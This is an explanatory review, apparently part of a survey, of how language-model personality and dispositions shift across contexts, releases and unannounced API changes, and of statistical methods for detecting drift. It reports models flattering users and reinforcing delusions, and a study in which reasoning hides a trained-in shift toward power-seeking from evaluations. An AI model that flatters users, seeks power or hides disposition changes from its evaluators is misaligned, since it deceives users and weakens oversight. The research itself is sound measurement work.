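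The wording of the question also matters. A person in a bar is probably more talkative than usual, and should say so if asked about the present moment. But most personality questionnaires cover what a person is generally like, and those answers should hardly depend on where the person is. If a model's general extraversion score rises because the prompt mentions a bar, its answers present a temporary state as a trait.

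Life events are harder to judge because they do change people. Wang and colleagues estimate from human research that a typical event shifts a trait by 0.035 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale. Claude's score dropped by more than 12 points after a described divorce. That is over one point per item on the same kind of scale, at least seven times the human estimate. But the human figures are averages from long-term studies, and someone who decided to divorce that morning might well give more extreme answers. A large shift would be reasonable if the model is playing that person on that day, but not if it is meant to show how the person has changed a year later.

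Some shifts are faults on almost any view. Haase and colleagues asked four models questions about foods, including pizza and cake, without assigning a persona. The questions were enough to make Gemini 3.1 Pro report severe eating-disorder symptoms, averaging 5.45 out of 6, which was higher than the score of the most severely ill of the five real patients. When the researchers told it to play a healthy 25-year-old woman, it scored 0 in all 50 runs.

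Too little change can also be a fault. Real patients who fill in the same eating-disorder questionnaire twice do not give identical answers, and Haase and colleagues cite retest correlations of about .81 to .94. A simulated patient that gives the same answer 50 times in a row is more consistent than the person it is supposed to represent. Similarly, an assistant that is equally chatty with a bored traveller and with someone reporting a fire has a stable style, but the person reporting the fire needs a short answer.

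## Does a model's personality survive a new release?

A new model version has different weights from the one it replaces, but it is less clear how much of the old version's character carries over. *The Moving Target* reports tests of three generations of each of four open model lines (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) on five trustworthiness benchmarks. The average change from one generation to the next was well above what noise alone would produce.

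Those benchmarks do not measure personality. Few studies have tested several versions from several developers with the same procedure, which is necessary to check whether versions in one family resemble each other more than they resemble rival models.

### Forty traits from pairs of answers

In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) compared versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini without asking the models to describe themselves. They define a personality trait as any characteristic of a model's answers, other than a capability, that distinguishes the model from others. Their 40 traits include politeness and humour, but also answer length and the use of bold text.

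Each version answered the same 500 prompts, which came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each answer next to GPT-4o's answer to the same prompt and decided which showed more of each trait, or that the trait did not apply. The resulting score, called strength, amounts to:

strength = share of prompts where the version shows more of the trait − share where GPT-4o does

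If the judge finds the version more polite on 40% of prompts and GPT-4o more polite on 20%, the strength for politeness is 0.20. Scores range from −1 to 1. The judge compares every version's answers with the same GPT-4o answers, so researchers can compare scores across versions.

For each model family and trait, Findeis and colleagues took the largest difference between any two versions, then averaged these differences over the 40 traits. The average was 0.26 for ChatGPT and 0.13 for both Claude and Gemini, so they describe ChatGPT's personality as less stable.

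The largest difference between versions can only grow as a study adds versions. This comparison included four versions of Claude and three from each of the other two families. If versions varied at random around a fixed level, the largest difference among four would be about 22% bigger on average than among three. The effect here is stronger, since leaving out the oldest version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, cuts Claude's figure from 0.13 to about 0.07. Longer gaps between releases also leave more time for change, but OpenAI released the three ChatGPT versions closer together than the other developers released theirs. Neither the number nor the spacing of releases can explain why ChatGPT has the highest figure.

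The measure also ignores the order of the versions, so it does not distinguish a single jump from a steady drift. The published scores for each version show that most of ChatGPT's instability comes from one release. The average change per trait was about 0.25 from GPT-5-Chat to GPT-5.1-Chat, but only 0.09 from GPT-5.1-Chat to GPT-5.3-Chat. Gemini changed by 0.13 and then 0.04, and Claude by 0.08, 0.04 and 0.04. Judging from the published confidence intervals, two samples from an unchanged version would differ by about 0.02.

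About 40% of ChatGPT's total change comes from four overlapping traits related to length and layout (verbosity, conciseness, structured formatting and bold text). Without them, ChatGPT still changed the most, but by a smaller margin, with an average of about 0.17 compared with 0.10 for Claude and 0.12 for Gemini.

### Common answers and unusual ones

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models a much narrower test, made up of 96 prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Most models received each prompt eight times. Hundreds of trees would be correct, but 95% of all answers to the tree prompt were "oak".

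Parikh scored each answer by its surprisal, which measures how rare the answer is among those of all the other models:

surprisal = −log2(share of the other models' answers that are the same)

"Oak" scores about 0.07 bits, and an answer that makes up one eighth of the others' answers scores 3 bits. A small adjustment keeps the score finite for an answer that no other model gave, which scores nearly 10 bits. A model's overall score is the average across its answers, and each extra bit means its answers are typically half as common. Overall scores ranged from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5, the most conventional model, to 5.30 for Phi-4.

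Claude models first moved towards the common answers, from 2.29 for Claude 3 Haiku to between 1.00 and 1.21 for the later Opus 4 models. Some fifth-generation models then moved away again, including Claude Opus 5 (1.67), Claude Fable 5 (1.76) and Claude Sonnet 5.5 (1.98). But Claude Sonnet 5 (1.19), Claude Fable 5.1 (1.30) and Claude Opus 5.5 (1.35) stayed much closer to the Opus 4 scores.

Fable 5 gave its unusual answers consistently, naming gouda as a cheese and mango as a fruit in all eight runs. But Sonnet 5, from the same generation, scored 0.57 bits lower, a difference almost as large as the whole reversal. A model family's measured change over time can therefore depend on which model a researcher picks to represent each generation.

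A score that depends on other models' answers could also change because those models changed. Parikh largely avoided this problem by testing old and new versions within a few months of each other and scoring them against the same pool. For 41 models tested twice, about three months apart, the pooled answers differed by 0.031 bits per category between the two tests, close to the 0.028 difference between two random halves of the same data.

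A change in default settings is harder to rule out. In 25 models that let users switch reasoning off, the average score was 1.54 with the usual settings and 2.10 without reasoning. If a developer turns reasoning on by default in a new version, that alone may make the model's answers more conventional.

Parikh also tested whether models from the same family share unusual answers. Of the 93 models with a relative in the study, 56 had unusual answers most similar to those of a model in their own family. About 43 would have done so if family members shared only a general tendency to pick common or rare answers. This is the clearest evidence that something specific to a family carries over from one release to the next, although the difference is modest and no single pair of models stood out.

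### Writing style and values

Rudnicka and Juzek (2026), in *Beyond "AI Language"*, compared texts that six models produced for an earlier study in 2024 with texts that six newer models produced from the same prompts. They analysed the 150 most common words in texts about health misinformation. The main dimension of variation, which accounted for 37.6% of the total, largely separated the older texts from the newer ones.

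All six of the 2024 models wrote formal, noun-heavy prose. Five of the six newer models used more words such as "because", "but" and "is". The exception, Mistral Nemo, was grouped with the newer models but came out in mid-2024, so it fits the pattern by release date. GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini were at opposite extremes of this range of styles. Rudnicka and Juzek conclude that a model's generation predicts its style better than its family does.

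The researchers also ran Mistral 7B twice more to check the method. The two new runs had nearly the same position and were close to the original, so noise cannot explain the gap between the generations. Still, only three families had models in both generations, and the newer GPT model was a small one.

The Claude and GPT models diverged in other habits. The newer Claude Haiku opened 46% of its texts with a safety disclaimer, the highest rate of any model, while GPT-5.4 Mini did so in 0.2%. Contractions, such as "don't" and "it's", rose from about 2,600 per million words in the older Haiku to 30,600 in the newer one, but barely changed between GPT-4o (about 1,100) and GPT-5.4 Mini (about 1,200).

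In the largest study of models' values, *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 queries based on the World Values Survey to each of 106 models. They converted the answers into scores on ten values, including tradition, achievement and stimulation (a liking for novelty and challenge). They report that successive releases in the same family have divergent profiles.

Their own table suggests more continuity in the GPT family. Stimulation was the top value for all six GPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5. But this is not distinctive of GPT, since DeepSeek and Kimi K2 had the same top value, and Kimi K2's first three values matched GPT-3.5's exactly. Among the Qwen models, size predicted the top value better than generation did. Achievement came first in the 3- and 4-billion-parameter models, regardless of generation, and self-direction came first in the larger ones.

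Zhang and colleagues also conclude that each family's answers cluster more tightly with each generation. Their plots of GPT, Qwen and Llama models show this, but in the table, GPT-5 has a wider spread (0.150) than GPT-4o (0.116) or GPT-3.5 (0.099). Most of the tightening in the GPT family probably happened between GPT-2 and the first chatbots.

*Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* (2026) reports that newer GPT versions, up to GPT-5.2, seemed less left-leaning than older ones but still had progressive personality profiles. Because the study covered only GPT models, it cannot show whether that profile is specific to GPT or common to most chatbots. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a study by Naser (2026) that traced moral values across released versions of 14 models. Kaplan adds that this study and several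 similar ones do not report how small a change they could detect.

### Have the families moved together and kept their order?

A shift towards less formal language is the clearest candidate for a change in mean level, with every family moving the same way. Contractions became more common in all three families in Rudnicka and Juzek's data, though only slightly from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 Mini. Scores for formal language also fell in all three families that Findeis and colleagues tested, but Claude's drop was small enough to be noise.

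The movement towards common answers is less general. Scores fell over successive releases in the GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen lines, while Claude's reversed and DeepSeek's followed no clear direction. Across all six lines, later releases tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of −.27. But some lines contain more small models in later years, and when Parikh compared only models of a similar class, the correlation shrank to −.12, which could easily be due to chance. In the study of gambles described earlier, newer GPT models became more risk-neutral, but that trend comes from only one developer's models.

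To show rank order, the table below gives the first and latest strength scores in *Feedback Forensics* for six of the 40 traits. It compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5-Chat with GPT-5.3-Chat, and Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Trait | Claude | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | −0.26 to 0.09 | 0.23 to −0.58 | 0.74 to 0.59 |
| More confident | 0.00 to 0.20 | 0.13 to 0.01 | 0.57 to 0.48 |
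| More formal | −0.10 to −0.16 | −0.06 to −0.43 | 0.17 to 0.01 |
| Friendlier | −0.17 to −0.01 | 0.26 to 0.14 | 0.48 to 0.04 |
| Ends with a question | −0.03 to 0.23 | 0.46 to 0.16 | −0.14 to −0.10 |
| Compliments the user | −0.07 to −0.01 | 0.20 to 0.00 | 0.55 to 0.03 |

Gemini stayed the most verbose, confident and formal of the three, but Claude and ChatGPT swapped second and third place on all three traits. Gemini also lost its lead in friendliness. The order for compliments stayed the same, but the scores are now too close for it to mean anything.

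These data cover too few model families to estimate rank-order stability. Three families have only six possible orders, so an unchanged order would occur by chance one time in six. Measuring 40 traits does not make up for this, because many of them are correlated. Parikh's study has six major model lines, but their oldest versions date from different years, so the lines have no common starting point.

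Whether model families grow more alike or further apart seems to depend on the trait. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) found that models rely on different moral principles and that these differences increase with capability. In *Feedback Forensics*, differences in how models use compliments shrink instead.

### When the developer means to change the character

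Developers sometimes retrain a model's character on purpose. In November 2025, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) announced that the company's most-used model was now "warmer by default and more conversational". OpenAI said it was responding to users who wanted a model that was enjoyable to talk to as well as smart. Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) reported that users had formed strong attachments to ChatGPT's personality and openly rebelled when it changed.

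OpenAI announced a warmer tone for GPT-5.1-Chat, but in Findeis and colleagues' scores, friendliness fell from 0.26 for GPT-5-Chat to −0.18 for GPT-5.1-Chat, and empathy fell from 0.15 to −0.09. Both accounts could be right. OpenAI's examples were replies to people who were stressed or had spilled coffee before a meeting, while many Arena prompts are ordinary requests for information. GPT-5.1-Chat's answers were also far less verbose, which leaves less room for friendly remarks. Findeis and colleagues tested the models outside the ChatGPT app, so the app's instructions and memory did not affect the answers.

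Character training can also have effects the developer did not want. Findeis and colleagues mention that OpenAI's models brought up goblins too often because of flawed personality training, and that the company withdrew an earlier version for flattering users too much.

A deliberate redesign changes a trait of the product, but the new weights count as a new subject. The default persona passes the test described earlier if the traits that the developer did not mean to change stay the same. In GPT-5.1-Chat, the largest changes were in length and layout, which OpenAI's announcement of the model did not mention. The new version therefore looks more like a different character than like the old one with a warmer manner. However, the test mostly covers style, and traits such as humour and ethical caution hardly differed between any of the versions, so their stability is weak evidence that the persona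 survived.

A model's answers can change even when its developer trains an existing base model further instead of starting again, which is the case most like ageing. DeepSeek built V3.2 this way, and it scored 3.23 bits in Parikh's study, compared with 1.61 for the earlier V3-0324, which has the same base. Their most frequent answers differed in 40 of the 96 categories. Many of V3.2's rare answers disappeared when Parikh set the temperature to 0, but a gap of about half a bit remained between the two models.

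Two versions of a model can also differ greatly when they exist at the same time. Around the release of Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, a separate experimental version was running on Chatbot Arena. Findeis and colleagues compared the two directly and found the Arena version more verbose (a strength of 0.97) and more enthusiastic (0.95) on nearly every prompt. The two are better described as related models with different training than as one model that changed.

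OpenAI kept GPT-5 available to paying users for three months after it released GPT-5.1, which left time for the blind side-by-side ratings described earlier. Such ratings would measure well how much a redesign changed the model, but they would not show that a trait had lasted on its own.

The same caution applies when scores match. If a developer trains each new version towards the same description of a friendly, honest assistant, the match reflects the developer's consistency. Traits that nobody set out to preserve are better evidence of inheritance, so the rare words that related models share in Parikh's data may be more informative than their friendliness, since it is unlikely that anyone trained a model to prefer a word like "gouda".

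## How can a change be detected when the model's name stays the same?

Developers announced most of the new versions discussed in the previous section, so researchers knew they were comparing two models. When a company changes a model without announcing it and keeps the old name, researchers may not know that the model has changed.

### What can change behind a name

Outside researchers usually reach a commercial model through an API, which lets their programs send prompts and receive replies. Each request includes a model name, which may refer to one fixed version or be an alias that the company can point at new weights at any time. For example, OpenAI's documentation describes "gpt-5-chat-latest" as pointing to the version of GPT-5 that ChatGPT currently uses.

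Edits to the system prompt can go unannounced too. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt reached users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. Two were blamed on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

The software and hardware that run the weights can also affect a model's outputs. To save money, a provider may store the weights less precisely (quantization) or switch to a lighter model at busy times. *API-TAIL* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which different serving software changed a model's outputs even though the weights and sampling settings were the same. The researcher's own tools can also add text to the model's context. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, intercepted the requests that a command-line program for Claude sends. At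 its most minimal setting, the program still added 136 characters of system text and a 369-character reminder about the computer environment.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a very cheap way to test whether the model behind an API has changed. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x" and record the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to the most likely next tokens. These numbers vary slightly between identical requests, partly because the provider processes each request together with other people's. The researchers therefore collect several replies at each of two times and measure the gap between the averages. They then run a permutation test, in which they repeatedly shuffle all the replies into two random groups and measure the gap each time. If the real gap is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, they conclude that something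 has changed.

In trials on small open-weight models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Chauvin and colleagues also used it to check 189 commercial API addresses hourly for more than four months. Their figures for six of the ten providers add up to 36 likely changes in about 31 years of combined tracking, or slightly more than one change per address per year.

This test detects changes well, but it does not show whether they affect a model's personality. New graphics hardware, for example, could trigger it without making the model ruder. The test also requires the probabilities, which only 23% of the addresses on one large gateway supplied. When it detects a change, researchers still have to repeat the personality test.

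### March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) drew wide attention to the problem. OpenAI offered March and June versions of both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the researchers could give all four the same tests. One test had 1,506 multiple-choice questions from opinion polls.

GPT-3.5 changed its answer to 27% of these questions between March and June. Chen and colleagues also ran each version twice, which made it possible to estimate how much of that change was noise. The March version's answers differed between runs on 2.8% of the questions, and the June version's on 7.0%. If the two versions had been identical, their answers would have differed about as often as they did between repeat runs, or about 5% of the time. Roughly 22 of the 27 percentage points are therefore more than noise.

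GPT-4 answered 97.6% of the poll questions in March but only 22.1% in June, when it tended to reply that an AI has no personal opinions. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. The June version had stopped writing out its reasoning and called almost every number composite, which gives a score of about 50% because half the numbers were prime. The drop therefore doesn't show a loss of mathematical ability. Both versions are long out of date, but the example still shows that a new response habit can be mistaken for a more basic change in the model.

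### A reversal in two months

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how chatbots respond to users who show signs of delusional or conspiratorial thinking. Another model, Kimi K2, played the user in 14 conversations of 20 turns each. Graders counted harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing a delusion, and helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help.

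The researchers tested ChatGPT-5 through "gpt-5-chat-latest" in early October 2025 and compared the results with mid-August tests that used the same 14 opening prompts. Harmful behaviour was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour in August, but helpful behaviour was clearly more common in October.

Each run had only 14 conversations, and the comparison included no repeat run from the same week. But ChatGPT-4o's results through its own API stayed roughly the same from August to October. If the grading or the simulated user had changed, those scores should have changed too, so the most likely explanation is that OpenAI had pointed the alias at a different model. Aliases are meant to allow this, but by October anyone who had read the August result would have had a very inaccurate picture of the model.

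Results from an API test may not apply to the product that people use. In October, ChatGPT-4o showed about 70% more harmful behaviour through the API than in the ChatGPT interface, although OpenAI intended the API version to match the one in ChatGPT.

### A month of daily judgments

*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) used ordinary chat interfaces, where the user controls even less. Twice a day from 13 September to 12 October 2026, five chatbot configurations rated the long-term effects of 40 actions by American presidents and 15 possible reforms. The ratings are about policy, but they also show how cautious, confident and talkative a chatbot is.

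On the scale for presidential actions (−5 to 5), two runs on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on average. Runs on consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than that. Vasilyev thinks the extra difference arose mostly because the items were put in a new random order each day, while both runs on the same day used the same order. A same-day repeat therefore understated the ordinary variation between days.

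Three shifts stood out from this variation:

- Claude Sonnet 5 usually gave January 2026 as the date when its knowledge ended, but on six days it gave August 2026. On those days its comments were 16% longer and it rated the reforms as less contested. In the middle of this period it gave the January date for one day, and both measures returned to normal.
- Mistral's chatbot changed on the day its interface did. Its comments on presidential actions grew from 31 to 90 characters on average, and its confidence in those ratings fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5.
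- Claude Opus 5 became more neutral and less confident on five days in the week before Anthropic released Opus 5.5. It gave the same knowledge date as always, so only its judgments revealed the change.

Vasilyev chose the five Opus days after looking at the data, which exaggerates the contrast. A fairer test compared all nine days before the release with all the days from the release onwards, and 11 of 12 measures still differed significantly. Opus also ran at two effort settings in separate conversations, and results from the two settings had a correlation of .93 across the month, which random sampling would not produce. Vasilyev does not know the cause, and Anthropic had published no change to the system prompt in that period.

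A study with waves on just the first and last days would have detected only the Mistral change, because both Claude models had returned to normal by the last day. Matching results from two waves therefore do not show that a model stayed the same in between.

### Bias that moves in parts

Anthropic promises in its documentation that it does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model name. Huang nevertheless reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved differently when asked the same questions seven weeks later.

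The questions were moral dilemmas. A consistent respondent who answers yes to "do you approve?" should answer no to "do you oppose?", but models often give the same answer to both. Huang separates this yes-no bias into components, including a bias towards the word "yes" or "no" and a bias towards whichever option comes first. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, the total bias was −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1, of which −0.70 came from the word and −0.21 from the position.

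In Sonnet 4.6, parts of the bias changed over the seven weeks while another part remained stable. In a small comparison of 11 matched groups of questions, Huang attributes a 0.09 shift in the bias towards the first option to the passage of time. The weights should have been fixed, so the serving software is one possible cause, but the data are not enough to identify the cause. A shift like this would also alter scores on a personality questionnaire that does not balance its wording and option order.

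A single changed answer is weak evidence that a model has changed. When Huang repeated identical prompts to GPT-5.6 Luna 3 to 14 days later, the model gave the same answer only 85.6% of the time. But its average moral stance moved by less than 0.001, with a 95% range of about ±0.025, so there was no sign of a lasting change.

### How small a change can a test detect?

In October 2026, Kaplan published a method designed to show the smallest change it can detect. It measures dispositions, such as whether a model turns down power or resources it does not need, lets its operator stop it, and refuses harmful requests. The first two have 30 questions each, and every question comes in six wordings. A separate model classifies each reply as aligned (the safe or proper answer) or not. Kaplan tested two small open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

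Both versions of a model answer the same questions, and Kaplan compares the answers question by question (a paired comparison). If a question is hard for both versions, its difficulty cancels out. The six wordings of a question tend to get similar answers, so Kaplan treats the 30 questions, not the 180 wordings, as independent evidence.

For the null test, Kaplan sampled every version twice. Across 40 model setups, the share of aligned answers about self-interest typically differed by about 3 percentage points between the two samples. The 95% interval for the difference wrongly excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, the 5% expected by chance.

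A measure that always gives the same result would pass a null test, so Kaplan also created changes of known strength. Each version was trained on 6,000 medical questions, and the share of answers containing subtly harmful advice, or dose, ranged from 0% to 100%. The main comparisons are with the version trained only on correct advice, because any extra training can change a model. For example, Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points after training on correct medical advice alone.

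To separate the classifier's noise from the models', Kaplan had the classifier score 600 replies a second time, and it gave 98.5% of them the same label. In the main comparisons of self-interest, the classifier accounted for 2% to 16% of the variability and the models' randomness for 73% to 96%. Asking more questions would therefore improve precision much more than using a better classifier. But this calculation covers only the classifier's random errors, not its biases.

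The smallest detectable change is 2.8 times the standard error of the comparison. A change that large has an 80% chance of passing the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors, which the reliable change index also uses. The table gives Kaplan's figures in percentage points.

| Model | Self-interest | Accepting oversight | Refusing harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, with reasoning | 2.5 to 3.2 | 5.2 to 5.7 | 11.1 to 14.7 |
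| Qwen, without reasoning | 6.5 to 8.0 | 8.6 to 8.7 | 21.7 to 23.3 |
| Llama | 8.3 to 10.8 | 7.6 to 11.3 | 19.6 to 20.5 |

Halving any of these figures requires four times as many questions. The test is most sensitive for Qwen with reasoning because that model gives the aligned answer about self-interest roughly 95% of the time, so its answers vary little. The test could hardly detect an improvement, though, because a rate that high leaves little room for one.

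When a comparison finds no significant change, Kaplan reports an equivalence bound, the largest change that could plausibly still be there. With reasoning on, the Qwen version trained on 75% harmful advice was within 3 points of the version trained on correct advice. This is more informative than "no significant change", which could also describe a test too weak to find anything. The bound is probably somewhat too narrow, because Kaplan ran these two versions on different servers, and the unmodified model's scores differed by up to 3 points between servers. A null test on one server misses that variation, much as Vasilyev's same-day repeats missed the effect of item order.

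An average over many traits can also hide a change in one of them. In a preliminary run covering seven dispositions, the fully harmful training had no detectable effect on the overall score, but the score for self-interest fell by about 18 points.

### Reasoning can hide a change

Kaplan's most striking result came from switching off Qwen's reasoning. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of aligned answers about self-interest. The last column gives the model's internal activity along a direction associated with power-seeking, as a percentage of the shift at the highest dose.

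| Harmful share of training | Answers after reasoning | Answers without reasoning | Internal reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 100% |

At a dose of 75%, scores hardly changed when the model reasoned before answering, but fell by 30 points when it didn't. In a separate experiment at the same dose, just 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the change, reducing the drop from 21 points to 5.

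Kaplan found no sign that the model reasoned toward a harmful position and then concealed it, since the reasoning was aligned about as often as the answers. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may mainly have changed how the model answers without reasoning. Reasoning may also let the model's original safety training take effect.

The internal readings support the view that the weights had changed, but they do not directly measure harm. Training on correct advice shifted the power-seeking reading without making the behaviour less aligned, and this shift was about twice as large as the further shift added by the harmful content.

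Whether this model was stable depends on whether the subject is the model as used with reasoning or its weights. Someone who used it only with reasoning would have seen nearly the same behaviour after the 75% training, although the weights had a different disposition. If a company later shortened the reasoning to save money, users could suddenly see the effect of training done months earlier. Personality tests should therefore be run with and without reasoning, and both results reported. Kaplan studied only two small models and changed them on purpose, so it is unknown how far the result applies to the largest models.

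### Is a rise from 0.4% to 0.9% real?

Suppose a study collects 1,000 replies from a model in March and another 1,000 in June, and finds 4 harmful replies in March and 9 in June. The rate has more than doubled, from 0.4% to 0.9%, but the increase is only five replies.

If the true rate stays at 0.4%, two samples of 1,000 replies will differ by at least five harmful replies about 11% of the time by chance, so an unchanged model could easily produce such a difference. If the rate had risen from 0.4% to 0.9%, a study of this size would detect the rise only about 28% of the time, so failing to find a significant rise would be weak evidence that the rate had not risen.

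Kaplan calculates that a study needs about 4,000 independent replies from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting this rise. The counts would then be about 16 and 36. Replies to different wordings of one question are not independent, and in Kaplan's data this dependence multiplied the variance by up to three. A threefold increase would raise the requirement to about 12,000 replies from each version. Even that is not enough if all the replies come from eight questions, because more replies do not add independent questions.

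### When the judge changes too

These calculations assume that the judge stays the same. If it wrongly marks 2% of acceptable replies as harmful, it adds about two points to the harmful rate at both waves, and the error cancels when researchers subtract one rate from the other. Missed cases make a real change look smaller, but they don't produce a false one. Kaplan's classifier recognised only 77% of known harmful medical answers, so a real rise of 10 points would appear as 7.7.

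A judge with a fixed bias can still report a false change if the replies change in a way that triggers the bias. Suppose the judge rates longer replies as warmer. If a new version writes replies three times as long, as Mistral's chatbot did with its comments, its warmth score will rise even if it is no warmer. A judge can also miss a change that affects only features of the replies it overlooks.

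Updating the judge between waves is more dangerous. If the old judge wrongly flags 0.4% of acceptable replies and the new one flags 0.9%, the measured rate of harmful replies will rise from 0.4% to 0.9%, as in the previous example, even for a model that never gives a harmful reply. A null test will not reveal the problem, because the new judge scores both samples the same way.

New chimpanzee raters cause the same difficulty, but a model's old replies are easy to keep and score again. In this invented example, both judges score the replies from both waves:

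| Share of replies marked harmful | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Wave 1 replies | 10% | 14% |
| Wave 2 replies | 12% | 16% |

A study that used each judge only for its own wave would report a rise from 10% to 16%. The full table shows that two of those six points came from the model and four from the judge. If the old judge is no longer available, the new one can score both sets of replies, which gives the correct rise of two points.

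A judge accessed through an API can also change without a new name. Researchers can prevent this by using an open-weight judge and keeping its weights and settings fixed, or detect it by having the judge score the same stored replies at every wave. If those scores shift by more than the judge's usual noise, the judge has changed.
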